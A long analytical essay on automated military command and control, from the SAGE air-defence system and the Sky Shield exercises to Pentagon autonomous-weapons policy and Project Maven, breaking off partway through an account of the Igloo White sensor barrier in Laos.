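# Automated command and control from SAGE to Project Maven: why it fell short of its promises, and what follows for military AI

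## What is automated command and control, and what would count as success?

Automated command and control is the use of computers, sensors and communications networks to do part of the work of locating forces, deciding what they should do, and sending them orders. The United States has pursued it since the 1950s. Supporters have mostly hoped for fuller battlefield awareness (knowledge of where enemy, friendly and civilian people and equipment are, and what they are doing) and faster decisions than people could make unaided. Critics reply that the programmes cost a great deal and fell short of what their sponsors promised, which may be true of some programmes and not of others.

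Four programmes supply most of the evidence. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was an air-defence system that the US Air Force developed in the 1950s and operated from 1958 until the early 1980s. Its large computers were meant to combine radar reports of approaching Soviet bombers and direct fighters and missiles towards the bombers. Igloo White ran from late 1967 to the early 1970s, during the Vietnam War. The Air Force dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos, to find trucks for aircraft to bomb.

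Network-centric warfare was a doctrine that American officers and defence officials adopted in the late 1990s and pursued through the 2000s. It aimed to link sensors, commanders and weapons so closely that they would all work from one shared picture and act on it before an enemy could. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting forces, beginning with computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images or video. Maven's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a software platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains the platform in detail.

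Command and control officially covers more than any of these machines does. The Department of Defense defines it as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over forces on a mission, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022). The primer divides the subject into who, what, when, where and how, and puts the technical systems that carry a commander's decisions to distant forces under "how". *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, from the Air Force's Air University, defines command as the lawful authority to assign missions to subordinates, and control as the communication of decisions and intent to them.

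Computers can take over much of the work of control, such as plotting positions, moving reports and sending orders. Command means having authority and responsibility, and it is hard to see how a faster machine could provide either. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was accurately named because it automated much of the control work but left command to people.

### The kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The American military names six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "fix" something is to identify it, to "target" it is to decide what to do about it, and to "engage" it is to strike it.

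*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes an air strike aimed at Saddam Hussein. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone supposedly spotted him in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to attack, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. About 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the bomber turned, which helps explain why people who want a faster kill chain focus on its early steps and the decision more than on aircraft speed. Hussein survived, and American troops captured him that December, so a fast kill chain can still fail to achieve its purpose.

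A simpler case shows what a computer can do at each step. Suppose an army wants to stop a truck carrying ammunition along a road at night and has a drone overhead.

The first step is to find it. Without automation, an analyst watches the drone's video until a warm shape moves. Software can scan the video instead and flag moments when something that looks like a vehicle appears. This is attractive because there is so much imagery to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from Maxar's satellites alone.

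The next step is identification. O'Reilly's *The Cyber Kill Chain®*, a textbook extract, defines the official term, "fix", as focusing sensors on the target and locating it in time and space. The attacker also has to determine what the target is. Computer vision can draw a box around a shape and label it "truck", and a computer can calculate its coordinates, but the shape doesn't reveal the cargo. Telling an ammunition truck from a farmer's takes other information, such as an intercepted radio message or a record of where the truck set out. A computer can show those reports together on one map, but it can't supply any that are missing.

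Tracking means following the same truck as it passes under trees or joins other traffic. Software predicts the truck's next position from its speed and heading, then matches the prediction against what the sensors detect. Computers are good at this when the sky or road is fairly empty. In traffic, the software can start following the wrong vehicle without anyone noticing.

Next, someone decides what to do, which includes choosing a weapon, weighing the risks and settling on a plan. Software can list and rank the aircraft within reach, and measure how close the truck is to the nearest house. The Maven Smart System, for example, lets a user compare aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel. It takes a different kind of judgement to decide whether the truck is worth attacking and how much danger to the people in that house is acceptable. A commander can hand those decisions to a machine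 only by writing a rule in advance and trusting that it will fit the particular case.

During the strike, a computer can transmit the order, steer the aircraft and guide the missile into the truck. Computers have guided missiles to their targets for decades.

The last step in the chain is battle damage assessment, which tries to establish what a strike destroyed. Software can help by comparing images from before and after. But a target that was visibly destroyed may have been empty or a decoy. Mistakes matter more than they seem to because commanders use the assessments to judge whether the whole system works.

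### Human in, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each action, on the loop when a person can only supervise and stop the system, and out of the loop when no person has any part in the action once it has begun. The Pentagon's policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), instead classifies weapons as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised or autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on autonomous weapons matches these categories, in order, to in, on and out of the loop.

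An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The directive's definition includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can call off an attack after the weapon has selected the target by itself. News reports often use "autonomous" only for weapons that nobody supervises, which makes the category look smaller than it is.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, alert an operator to them, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and home in, as long as an operator has chosen the individual target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but all tanks of a given model do not. So a missile that an operator sends against one convoy of ammunition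 trucks is semi-autonomous, while a missile that patrols the road and attacks any truck it detects is autonomous, even if the two have identical sensors and software.

The line can blur in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the commander's original choice of target still permits the drones to hunt for the tanks one by one.

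One machine can also fit more than one of these categories. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the human in the loop. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s and arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Armies have therefore had some ability to take people out of the loop for more than thirty years, and how far they use it is partly a choice.

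American policy leaves that choice fairly open. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and commentators often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For most autonomous weapons, it also requires a review by three senior officials before formal development and another before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

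Nobody has clearly defined "appropriate". In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would make the phrase more specific, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require, for instance, a way for operators to intervene in or end an attack, and records of the data and logic used to select each target. Even a rule requiring a person in every loop would not ensure that the person had the time and information to refuse.

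### Awareness, advice and the decision to fire

The loop positions describe what the person does. Systems also differ in what the software does, since a computer can automate awareness (where things are), advice (what to do about them) or the decision to fire. Public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System show all three stages on one screen. A yellow box around a vehicle provides awareness, and a comparison of aircraft that could attack it provides advice. The user then orders the strike, so a person still makes the decision.

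A mistake does more harm at later stages. A false detection wastes a minute of an analyst's time if the analyst checks it. A poor recommendation can sway a tired officer, and a wrong automated decision to fire can kill someone before anyone has reviewed it. Success at one stage is therefore weak evidence of success at the next. Software that labels trucks correctly nine times in ten could be very useful to an analyst but unfit to fire on its own.

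CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon draws the boundary of autonomous weapons in the wrong place. Pentagon policy still treats the weapon as the thing that flies, while the software that merges sensor reports, assigns targets and times attacks may soon select the targets. That argument seems right, because if the test is who selects the target, it should not matter whether the selection happens inside a missile or on a server. But the paper also puts inside the boundary any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include a great deal of advisory software whose users still choose every target. Distinguishing software that advises from software that decides avoids this problem.

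### Four yardsticks

People who disagree about whether a programme worked are often answering different questions. Four are worth keeping separate:

1. Did the equipment function?
2. Did it improve the military task, such as intercepting bombers or destroying trucks?
3. Did it change the campaign?
4. Did it reduce the need for people?

The first question is hard to answer because equipment that works on a test range may not work against an enemy. A countermeasure is anything an enemy does to blind, jam, deceive or avoid a system. The Department of Defense counts jamming and decoys among the causes of a weapon's failure, and its directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for such checks, but in the same year the Pentagon's budget request would cut that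 office by two thirds.

A system can pass the first test and fail the others. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 trucks set out each night and the army at the far end needs 60 truckloads. Sensors detect 90 of the trucks, aircraft reach 30 of those in time, and half the attacks succeed, so 15 trucks are destroyed and 85 arrive. Better software then doubles the number of trucks the aircraft reach to 60, so 30 are destroyed and 70 arrive. The sensors work very well and the aircraft destroy twice as many trucks as before, but the army still receives more than it needs.

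Then the enemy adds 50 decoys that the sensors cannot distinguish from trucks. The aircraft still make 60 attacks, but a third of them are now aimed at decoys, so only 20 real trucks burn and 80 get through. Throughput, the number of targets a system handles in a given time regardless of accuracy, has not changed. If nobody can tell a burnt decoy from a burnt truck, the official count of trucks destroyed will not change either.

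The second yardstick also needs a baseline, which is often missing. For example, CSIS notes that precise figures on how the military handled its drone video before Maven are not public.

On the fourth, much depends on which people are counted. CSIS cites an assessment in which an Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of a 2003 cell with more than 2,000. That is a large reduction within the cell, but it leaves out the people who build the software, label its training images or keep its data flowing. "Unmanned" weapons need people too. CSIS reports that in Ukraine it takes three to six people to put one small piloted drone on a target, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision. Needing fewer people also doesn't mean taking people out of the loop. An air force could replace a hundred analysts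 with software and still have one officer approve every strike.

Whether a programme fell short depends on what its sponsors promised. Needing a large staff is a failure only if the system was meant to save manpower. In hindsight, critics measure an old system against perfect knowledge of the battlefield, which its builders may never have promised, while defenders point to some smaller benefit that nobody mentioned when asking for the money. The fair standard is what sponsors put on record at the time, in specifications, budget requests, speeches and testimony.

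Those records do not all deserve the same weight. An engineer's specification is usually more careful than a general's speech, and contractors, as Just Security observes, tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Some promises are also too vague to test. In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record (one with its own approved, lasting place in the defence budget) to maintain "our data-driven decision advantage". It is hard to think of a measurement that would show this advantage had been lost. By contrast, a promise to stop the trucks on a road, or to guide fighters to incoming bombers, can be checked against what happened.

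## Did SAGE automate the air defence of North America?

The United States built SAGE because the Soviet Union had acquired an atomic bomb. On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft landed in Alaska with filter papers that had collected radioactive debris east of the Kamchatka Peninsula. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later designed SAGE, only an atomic explosion could explain the amount. A few bombers could now destroy cities, which had previously taken whole fleets.

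In 1949, American air defence still worked much as it had in the Second World War. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* describes controllers calculating flight paths with slide rules and paper charts and marking them in grease on Plexiglas boards. The Air Force was building a network of 75 radar stations, but some experts thought it would stop only 5 to 30 per cent of an attacking force. That estimate comes from McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*, an official history by the Air Defense Command, the Air Force command that would operate SAGE.

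The Air Force asked a committee led by George Valley, an MIT physicist, how to improve air defence. The Valley Committee, formally the Air Defense Systems Engineering Committee, took an early interest in using a digital computer to combine reports from many radars. In 1951 MIT ran a larger study, Project Charles, and Valley led its panel on the long-term future of aircraft warning and control. The study's director, F. W. Loomis, wrote that the group could not point to "any new invention, comparable with radar" that would solve the problem simply, but he expected high-speed computers to be important in air defence.

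A year later, in the summer of 1952, about 30 scientists met to review Lincoln Laboratory's early work and made a bolder promise. They concluded that existing and planned defences would destroy at most 20 per cent of attacking bombers, and that a concentrated effort might raise that to 60 to 70 per cent. This is still the clearest figure that anyone attached to the project, but it would be unfair to judge SAGE alone by it, because the plan combined automatic communications and control with a line of warning radars across northern Canada, better interceptors and new missiles.

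General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, thought the number unrealistic. He told Congress in March 1953 that a defence that stopped 25 per cent of attackers was highly capable, and pointed out that Germany had lost only 6 to 8 per cent of its bombers during the Battle of Britain. But those small losses added up because German crews had to keep coming back, whereas an attacker with atomic bombs might need to get through only once. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a thermonuclear device, and that October the National Security Council approved an automated air-defence system.

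### From a radar echo to an interceptor

SAGE used long-range radars to watch most of the airspace and smaller "gap-filler" radars to cover low altitudes, where hills and the curve of the Earth hide aircraft from a distant antenna. Electronic equipment at each long-range site converted the echoes into digital messages and sent them over telephone lines to a direction centre, a windowless concrete blockhouse that controlled the air battle for its sector.

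Each direction centre held an IBM AN/FSQ-7 computer, which weighed about 250 tons and contained some 49,000 vacuum tubes. The machine consisted of two computers that shared inputs and displays, so that one could take over if the other failed. It combined into a track the radar echoes that seemed to come from the same aircraft.

The next job was to work out whose aircraft it was. About 600 civilian flights approached the continent each day, and SAGE could check their tracks against their flight plans. Operators sat at round display screens and pointed a light gun, a hand-held light sensor, at a blip to tell the computer which aircraft they meant. Smithsonian magazine describes them doing this in a 1961 exercise. Squeezing the gun marked a blip P for "pending", and the letter later changed to F for "friendly" or K for "faker", an aircraft playing the enemy. If an airliner strayed too far from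 its planned route, controllers tried to reach it by radio, and if that failed, an interceptor went up to look.

For a hostile track, the computer calculated where a fighter could intercept the bomber and radioed steering instructions to the pilot. It could do the same for the Bomarc, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, guiding it towards the bomber until the missile's own radar could take over. Combat centres, which ranked above the direction centres, each supervised several sectors.

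SAGE kept a human in the loop. *IBM SAGE*, on Ed Thelen's website, compares the system to a factory's control system, with radars as sensors, fighters and missiles as actuators, and a computer in the middle presenting data "to operators for human decisions". People judged whether an unknown aircraft was hostile, chose the weapon and authorized its use. If they sent a fighter, its pilot made the final attack. A person also decided whether to launch the Bomarc missile, although machinery did nearly all the work after launch.

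The Army also resisted giving SAGE control of its Nike missiles, which defended individual cities and bases. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded the Army's anti-aircraft forces, warned in December 1955 that SAGE would be "dangerously sensitive" to radar jamming and broken communications. He wanted his missile batteries to receive SAGE's information but choose their own targets. As a compromise, the Secretary of Defense decided in 1956 that SAGE would have overall control but that its commands would reach the batteries through the Army's own system, Missile Master. The two systems sent data at different speeds, so engineers had to develop a converter.

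The system took longer to get working than planned. Lincoln Laboratory admitted in June 1956 that the main computer program was almost a year behind because it had too few programmers and too little time on the prototype computer. The first direction centre, at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, therefore opened in June 1958 instead of July 1957. The early computers had too little memory to follow the specified 400 aircraft at once and could follow only about 100. The Air Force installed them anyway and planned to add memory later. By October 1961, according to Smithsonian magazine, the computer at McGuire could follow 400.

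### The Sky Shield exercises

Soviet bombers never attacked, so the best evidence of how SAGE might have performed in war comes from exercises. The largest were the Sky Shield exercises of 1960, 1961 and 1962. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, ran them to test the continent's defences. American bombers played the Soviet force, and eight British Vulcans joined them in 1961. The American and Canadian governments grounded civilian aircraft so that the bombers could jam radars and fighters could chase them without endangering airliners.

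In the first exercise, early in the morning of 10 September 1960, about 360 interceptors flew 1,129 sorties against 310 bombers and tried to engage a bomber on 730 of them. Missile crews simulated about 400 more engagements. The second exercise, on 14 October 1961, lasted 12 hours and involved 50% more sorties. The bombers approached over the Arctic and from the Atlantic, some at low altitude and some very high. A fighter found the first Vulcan near Labrador, but the other Vulcans flew on across eastern Canada and landed in Newfoundland without meeting a fighter.

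NORAD kept its results secret until 1997, when the government declassified most of them. Smithsonian magazine gives the main figures:

- Nearly half of the flights at low altitude escaped detection.
- Of the flights that radar did detect at first, 40 per cent then shook off tracking by changing altitude or the size or shape of their formation.
- SAGE tracked less than a third of the total mileage that aircraft flew within radar coverage.
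- The defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of the bombers.

Much of the trouble came from chaff, strips of metal-coated filament that bombers drop to fill radar screens with false echoes. NORAD had prepared for sophisticated electronic jamming, but this cheaper countermeasure degraded SAGE so badly that operators had to go back to tracking by hand. They often couldn't make out the bombers until the bombers were close enough to release their weapons.

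The Air National Guard's 142nd Wing also gives an interception rate of about 25 per cent in *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*, but its account resembles the magazine's closely enough that it may not be independent.

General Laurence Kuter, who commanded NORAD during the first two exercises, objected to treating them as a contest. He said the bombers had presented themselves as targets so that crews could practise using the system, and that "many restrictions imposed in the interest of flight safety" had distorted the results. He also pointed out that the exercises omitted nuclear explosions and other battle damage.

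Kuter was right that these were poor conditions for measuring a kill rate, but several of the distortions he mentioned, and others he didn't, would have helped the defenders. A real attack would probably have destroyed some radars and direction centres. NORAD counted anything below 5,000 feet as low altitude and acknowledged that a real enemy would fly lower still, where its radar coverage was weakest. The defenders also knew the date weeks in advance, and they had far fewer aircraft to identify because airliners were grounded. Other distortions hurt the defenders. Safety rules must have held back some fighters, and some bomber crews flew lower than their orders allowed. On balance, the figure of a quarter seems to overstate how well the defence would have done in a real attack.

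A better objection is that SAGE was not finished. Its last direction centre, at Sioux City, opened in December 1961, after two of the three exercises, and the published figures do not separate the three. They describe a continental defence in which SAGE was still replacing older methods, so those methods may have caused some of the failures.

Another set of tests came closer to isolating SAGE itself. In 1961 and 1962, in a project called Deep River, the Air Force flew 12 missions of 30 to 40 bombers each against SAGE and Missile Master in one region. According to a NORAD history of its efforts against jamming, the tests showed that SAGE's surveillance of a moderate-sized force at high altitude was "practically 100 percent effective" without jamming. Chaff and moderate jamming, which concentrated on one frequency at a time, impaired it slightly. Barrage jamming, which floods a wide band of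 frequencies with noise, impaired it seriously. Skilful manoeuvres increased the effect of either kind of jamming.

Deep River helps explain how engineers could say SAGE worked while exercises kept going badly. The computer could follow aircraft very well if the radars gave it clean data, but an enemy would try to prevent that. Chaff did less harm in Deep River than in Sky Shield, perhaps because the attacking forces were smaller and flew high.

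The Air Force knew about the danger of jamming before SAGE opened. In October 1956 and January 1957, American bombers with new jammers flew through the air-defence network and completely jammed its radars. NORAD asked repeatedly for improvements, but money and equipment arrived slowly. By the end of 1962, it had installed only 20 of the 56 new search radars it was counting on to resist jamming.

### Why good parts can make a weak defence

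To stop a bomber, the defenders have to detect it, keep track of it and then hit it. The share of bombers they stop is therefore the product of three rates:

share stopped = share detected × share of those kept in track × share of those hit

Taken at face value, the Sky Shield figures mean that radar would detect half the bombers and keep track of 60 per cent of those, leaving 30 in every 100 in track (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). If interceptors then stopped 80 per cent of those 30, which would be an excellent performance, they would stop 24 and the other 76 would get through.

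That comes very close to NORAD's overall result of no more than a quarter, but the match may be a coincidence. The detection figure covers only low-altitude flights, while the 40 per cent loss seems to cover every flight that radar first detected. Radar detects high-flying aircraft more easily. If half the bombers flew high and radar detected all of them, it would detect 75 bombers in 100 and keep track of 45. A total of 25 stopped would then mean that interceptors stopped only 56 per cent of the bombers still being tracked. The interceptors would account for much more of the failure in that case, so the published figures don't show which stage was weakest.

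The scientists of 1952 were ambitious. The defence would destroy a bomber only if all three stages succeeded, so to destroy 65 per cent of the bombers, the middle of the range the scientists hoped for, each stage would have to succeed about 87 per cent of the time. If each stage worked 70 per cent of the time, the defence would stop only about a third of the bombers. Other automated defences have worked, but SAGE had to keep all three success rates high across a continent, against an enemy who would attack wherever the defence was weakest.

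In the same calculation, better detection would stop more bombers than better interceptors. With half the bombers undetected and 40 per cent of those detected then lost, even perfect interceptors would stop only 30 in 100. Raising detection from 50 to 90 per cent would stop 43, with interceptors still hitting 80 per cent of their targets. A faster computer in the direction centre would do little to stop bombers that radar had not detected.

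Real defences do a little better than this because they give the defender more than one chance. A bomber that escaped the fighters would still have had to pass the Bomarcs and then the Nike batteries around its target. The Nike batteries had their own radars and might find an aircraft that SAGE had lost, which was one good reason for the Army to want them to be able to fight independently. Still, NORAD's estimate of a quarter was for the whole defence, so these extra chances were not enough to make it effective.

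NORAD estimated in the early 1960s that the Soviet Union could send about 200 bombers over North America in a first strike and bring them home again. If the defenders stopped a quarter of them, 150 would get through. Vandenberg would have called that a highly capable defence, and it would have inflicted heavy losses on an attacker in a long conventional war, but it could not have saved the country in a nuclear war.

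### Soft blockhouses in a missile age

SAGE was also vulnerable to ballistic missiles, a weakness that better radars could not fix. On 4 October 1957, nearly nine months before the first direction centre opened, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could soon carry a warhead to America. SAGE could not detect ballistic missiles or direct weapons against them, and its blockhouses were large, conspicuous and easy to hit. McMullen writes in *Command and Control Planning, 1958-1965* that a handful of missiles could cripple the defences against bombers. A sensible enemy would therefore fire its missiles before sending its bombers.

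Wikipedia's *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment* says the buildings were designed to withstand 5 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, which is about enough to wreck an ordinary house. This is much more plausible than Smithsonian magazine's claim that they could resist anything except a direct nuclear hit, because the Air Force itself called these centres "soft" and spent two years planning stronger ones.

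The replacements were to be the Super Combat Centers. A November 1958 plan proposed nine in the United States and one in Canada, in buildings that could withstand pressures of at least 100 pounds per square inch. A revised plan raised that to 200. New IBM computers would use transistors instead of vacuum tubes, which would make them much smaller and, by IBM's estimate, seven times faster. Each centre would be able to run the air battle for its whole area, about 1,000 miles across, if the direction centres below it failed.

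The Air Defense Command expected this hardened system to cost $2.467 billion through fiscal year 1964, about 12 per cent more than the $2.195 billion for the soft one already under construction. The extra money might have given SAGE some chance of surviving the start of a war. In June 1959 the Department of Defense cut the number of centres from ten to seven, and early in 1960 a Department study recommended leaving the whole system soft because hardening cost too much. The Air Defense Command replied that the soft version would cost more. On 30 March 1960 the Air Force cancelled all the Super Combat Centers, citing "severe resource limitations" and more urgent military needs.

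The Air Force understandably gave its own missiles and bombers priority over air defence. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, describes how the purpose of early warning changed during the 1960s. Warning had mainly served to alert the fighters and missiles that would defend the country. Because there was no working defence against ballistic missiles, its main purpose became to give American bombers time to take off and leaders time to decide how to retaliate. Planners increasingly expected Soviet bombers to come in a second wave, after the missiles. The United States had begun closing parts of its northern line of bomber-warning radars by 1963.

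The government had nearly finished SAGE but did not expect it to survive a missile attack. In May 1961 the Pentagon's research and engineering office recommended keeping SAGE, but "only as a pre-battle system". The Air Force began planning a backup that could direct fighters after missiles had destroyed the direction centres, and paid for it partly by buying fewer new radars for SAGE. McMullen notes the irony that the backup plans became firm at about the time SAGE was completed.

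The first, manual version of the backup began operating by December 1962. People would track bombers and direct fighters much as they had before SAGE, from radar stations that the planners hoped were too far from likely targets to be hit. Canada had not yet agreed to take part, so the network stopped at the border, although the bombers would probably cross Canada first. A later version was to use small computers, each following at least 40 tracks and controlling at least ten interceptions at once. Each would handle far less than a SAGE direction centre could, but they would be spread among many more places.

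### The cost

Estimates of SAGE's cost vary widely, mainly because they count different things. In January 1954 the Air Defense Command expected a complete system of 46 direction centres to cost $1.128 billion. By November 1958 the estimate for the soft system had reached $2.195 billion, nearly twice as much, although the Air Force now planned fewer centres. The two estimates may not cover the same items.

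*The SAGE Story*, from MITRE, the engineering organization that grew out of the project, says that SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. Using the 1958 estimate, this is true only if the figures are not adjusted for inflation. The claim could easily be true of a broader total that included radars, wages and running costs. The highest estimate is the National Security Council's 1953 figure of $20 billion over five years for the entire programme of air-defence improvements. That programme included far more than SAGE, but SAGE would have been useless without many of its other parts.

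The cost of running SAGE surprised Congress more than the computers did. In 1956 the Air Force told the House Appropriations Committee that telephone lines for the finished system might cost $200 million or more a year. McMullen reports that a bulk discount lowered the estimate to $148 million. At that rate, eight years of telephone service would have cost more than the 1954 estimate for the whole system.

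### The case for SAGE

SAGE's strongest claim to success is in computing. In the early 1950s most computers processed data in batches and printed the results later. SAGE had to keep up with aircraft in flight, accept instructions from dozens of people at once and exchange data with distant machines over telephone lines. To do this, its builders developed larger memories, interactive screens and some of the biggest programs anyone had attempted. The Air Force gave much of the programming to the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, partly because programmers were scarce and RAND already employed some. People trained on SAGE and ideas tested there spread into civilian computing.

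Air traffic control also benefited, since much of civilian controllers' work is following airliners and checking them against flight plans. The Federal Aviation Agency worked with the Air Force on a programme to combine SAGE's information with its own, and the two shared some radars. The third Sky Shield exercise also tested how quickly controllers could clear the skies in an emergency. They brought 263 military jets, standing in for civilian aircraft, safely to the ground across the United States in 72 minutes. The government had not funded SAGE for these benefits, and might have obtained them more cheaply from a civilian programme.

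Deterrence is the hardest benefit to judge. A defence that stops a quarter of the bombers makes an attack less certain to succeed, and Soviet planners did not have NORAD's secret results, so they may have thought SAGE was better than it was. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Air Defense* counts the ability to defend against bombers among America's military advantages in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. *Operation Sky Shield* (Johnson, 2025) argues that the Sky Shield exercises also exposed the weakness of flying in formation at high altitude, and that American bombers switched to flying alone at low altitude as a result.

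If SAGE and its fighters could force experienced American crews to change their tactics, they would probably have forced Soviet crews to change theirs. But the defence was weakest against low-flying bombers, so switching to low flight would have helped the attackers. It is also hard to credit SAGE with the Soviet turn to missiles, because a missile that arrives in half an hour and cannot be shot down is attractive whether or not the other side has good fighters. Without Soviet planning documents that mention SAGE, its deterrent value remains a reasonable guess.

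SAGE stayed in service until 1983, long after its vacuum tubes had become obsolete, partly because it was useful in peacetime. It could watch the borders of North American airspace, identify unknown aircraft and send fighters to look at them, none of which required it to survive a nuclear attack. The Air Force also modified eight of SAGE's long-range radars to watch for missiles from Soviet submarines, which they could detect three to seven minutes before impact.

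## Did electronic sensors stop traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail?

In the late 1960s the Air Force used automated detection to look for trucks hidden under jungle on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. The trail was the network of roads, rivers and footpaths by which North Vietnam sent soldiers and supplies through Laos to South Vietnam. It began in 1959 as a few mountain tracks for porters. It may eventually have had 12,000 miles of roads and trails, according to *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history (Nalty, 2005).

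By early 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was losing faith in the bombing of North Vietnam, which had gone on for almost a year without much effect on the fighting in the South. That January Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, proposed to an assistant secretary of defense a 160-mile barrier of minefields, barbed wire, ditches and strong points across Vietnam and Laos. If the barrier stopped infiltration into the South, the bombing could end. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it would need six or seven divisions and take up to four years to build, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) recounts.

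McNamara asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who did summer studies for the Pentagon, to look into it anyway. They replaced most of the fence with sensors and aircraft. Deitchman, in *An Insider's Account*, recalls devising the basic scheme with five of them in an afternoon. That August, *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) reported that a first version could use nearly ready equipment and might be in place "by a year or so from go-ahead". It would cost about $800 million a year to run. Aircraft would scatter some 20 million small mines and 1,600 microphones each month, monitor the microphones day and night, and drop cluster bombs on whatever they heard.

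The scientists wanted to reduce the flow of supplies enough that what got through would probably not meet the enemy's needs. They designed the system to detect nearly every moving target on the roads and main trails and to destroy about 30 per cent of them, before allowing for countermeasures.

Even on the scientists' own assumptions, the attacks would not have closed the trail. For planning purposes, they assumed that trucks carried 180 tons of supplies a day. If each truck faced one attack with a 30 per cent chance of success, and the North Vietnamese kept driving, 126 tons a day would still arrive. The same study considered that the main communist units in the South might need as little as 10 tons a day. The plan therefore depended on North Vietnam deciding that the losses were too high, which the scientists openly acknowledged was an assumption.

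They also expected the North Vietnamese to find countermeasures within months, including decoys, false signals and more anti-aircraft guns. They thought the barrier worth building only if engineers kept improving it. It would pit "a technical system against highly determined and ingenious human beings". They warned that its success would be hard to measure, because the enemy had stockpiles in the South and nobody had good figures for the existing traffic.

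### Half of the McNamara Line

McNamara set up a task force under Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird on 15 September 1966, without waiting for the Joint Chiefs to comment on the study. The next month he told President Johnson that the system would cost about $1 billion. Its eastern part would be a ground barrier just south of the demilitarized zone between the two Vietnams, and its western part would consist of sensors, mines and air strikes in Laos. The press called the barrier the McNamara Line.

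The ground barrier failed early. According to *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, a 1971 audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, engineers were to clear strips up to 150 metres deep along about 27 kilometres, fence them with barbed wire, and fill them with mines and sensors. The Marines, who had to build it while fighting in the same area, disliked the idea. So did General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, though he would predict an automated battlefield in 1969. He pointed out that any fence, electronic or not, needs men to cover it with fire. In January 1968 commanders took the barrier's sensors to defend Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base, and work on the barrier never resumed. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird announced its cancellation in March 1969.

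The air-supported part in Laos, code-named Igloo White, survived. Its first relay aircraft flew an operational mission on 25 November 1967, 14 months after Starbird's appointment. The scientists' schedule had therefore been about right, whereas SAGE had been almost a year late. GAO credited Starbird's organization with few false starts and with cutting development time for most items from the usual six years to between 15 and 21 months. But Igloo White did less than the scientists had planned. The sensors meant for detecting soldiers on foot had gone to Khe Sanh, and the system in Laos remained mainly a way of finding trucks.

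### From a passing truck to an air strike

Igloo White used about 20,000 sensors. Aircraft dropped them in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would work after landing. Acoustic sensors detected engines and voices. Some hung in the treetops from camouflaged parachutes, and others stuck in the ground like darts. Seismic sensors, the most common kind, detected vibrations. They buried themselves in the ground, leaving only an antenna that looked like a weed.

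The sensors' radio signals were too weak to reach the control centre in Thailand, so aircraft circled over the trail 24 hours a day to relay them. The early relay aircraft each carried 17 or 18 people. The centre, at Nakhon Phanom air base, belonged to a unit called Task Force Alpha and had a staff of about 400. Two IBM 360/65 computers, the most powerful then available, stored maps of the known trail and the recorded position of every sensor, so they could show analysts where a sensor had gone off.

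Wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals, particularly frogs, all set off the seismic sensors, so analysts looked for a sequence of signals. If three sensors a mile apart along a road went off in order, six minutes apart, that suggested a vehicle moving at ten miles an hour, which should reach a river crossing five miles further on in half an hour. If the next sensor stayed silent, the truck had probably pulled into a hidden truck park, which aircraft could bomb later.

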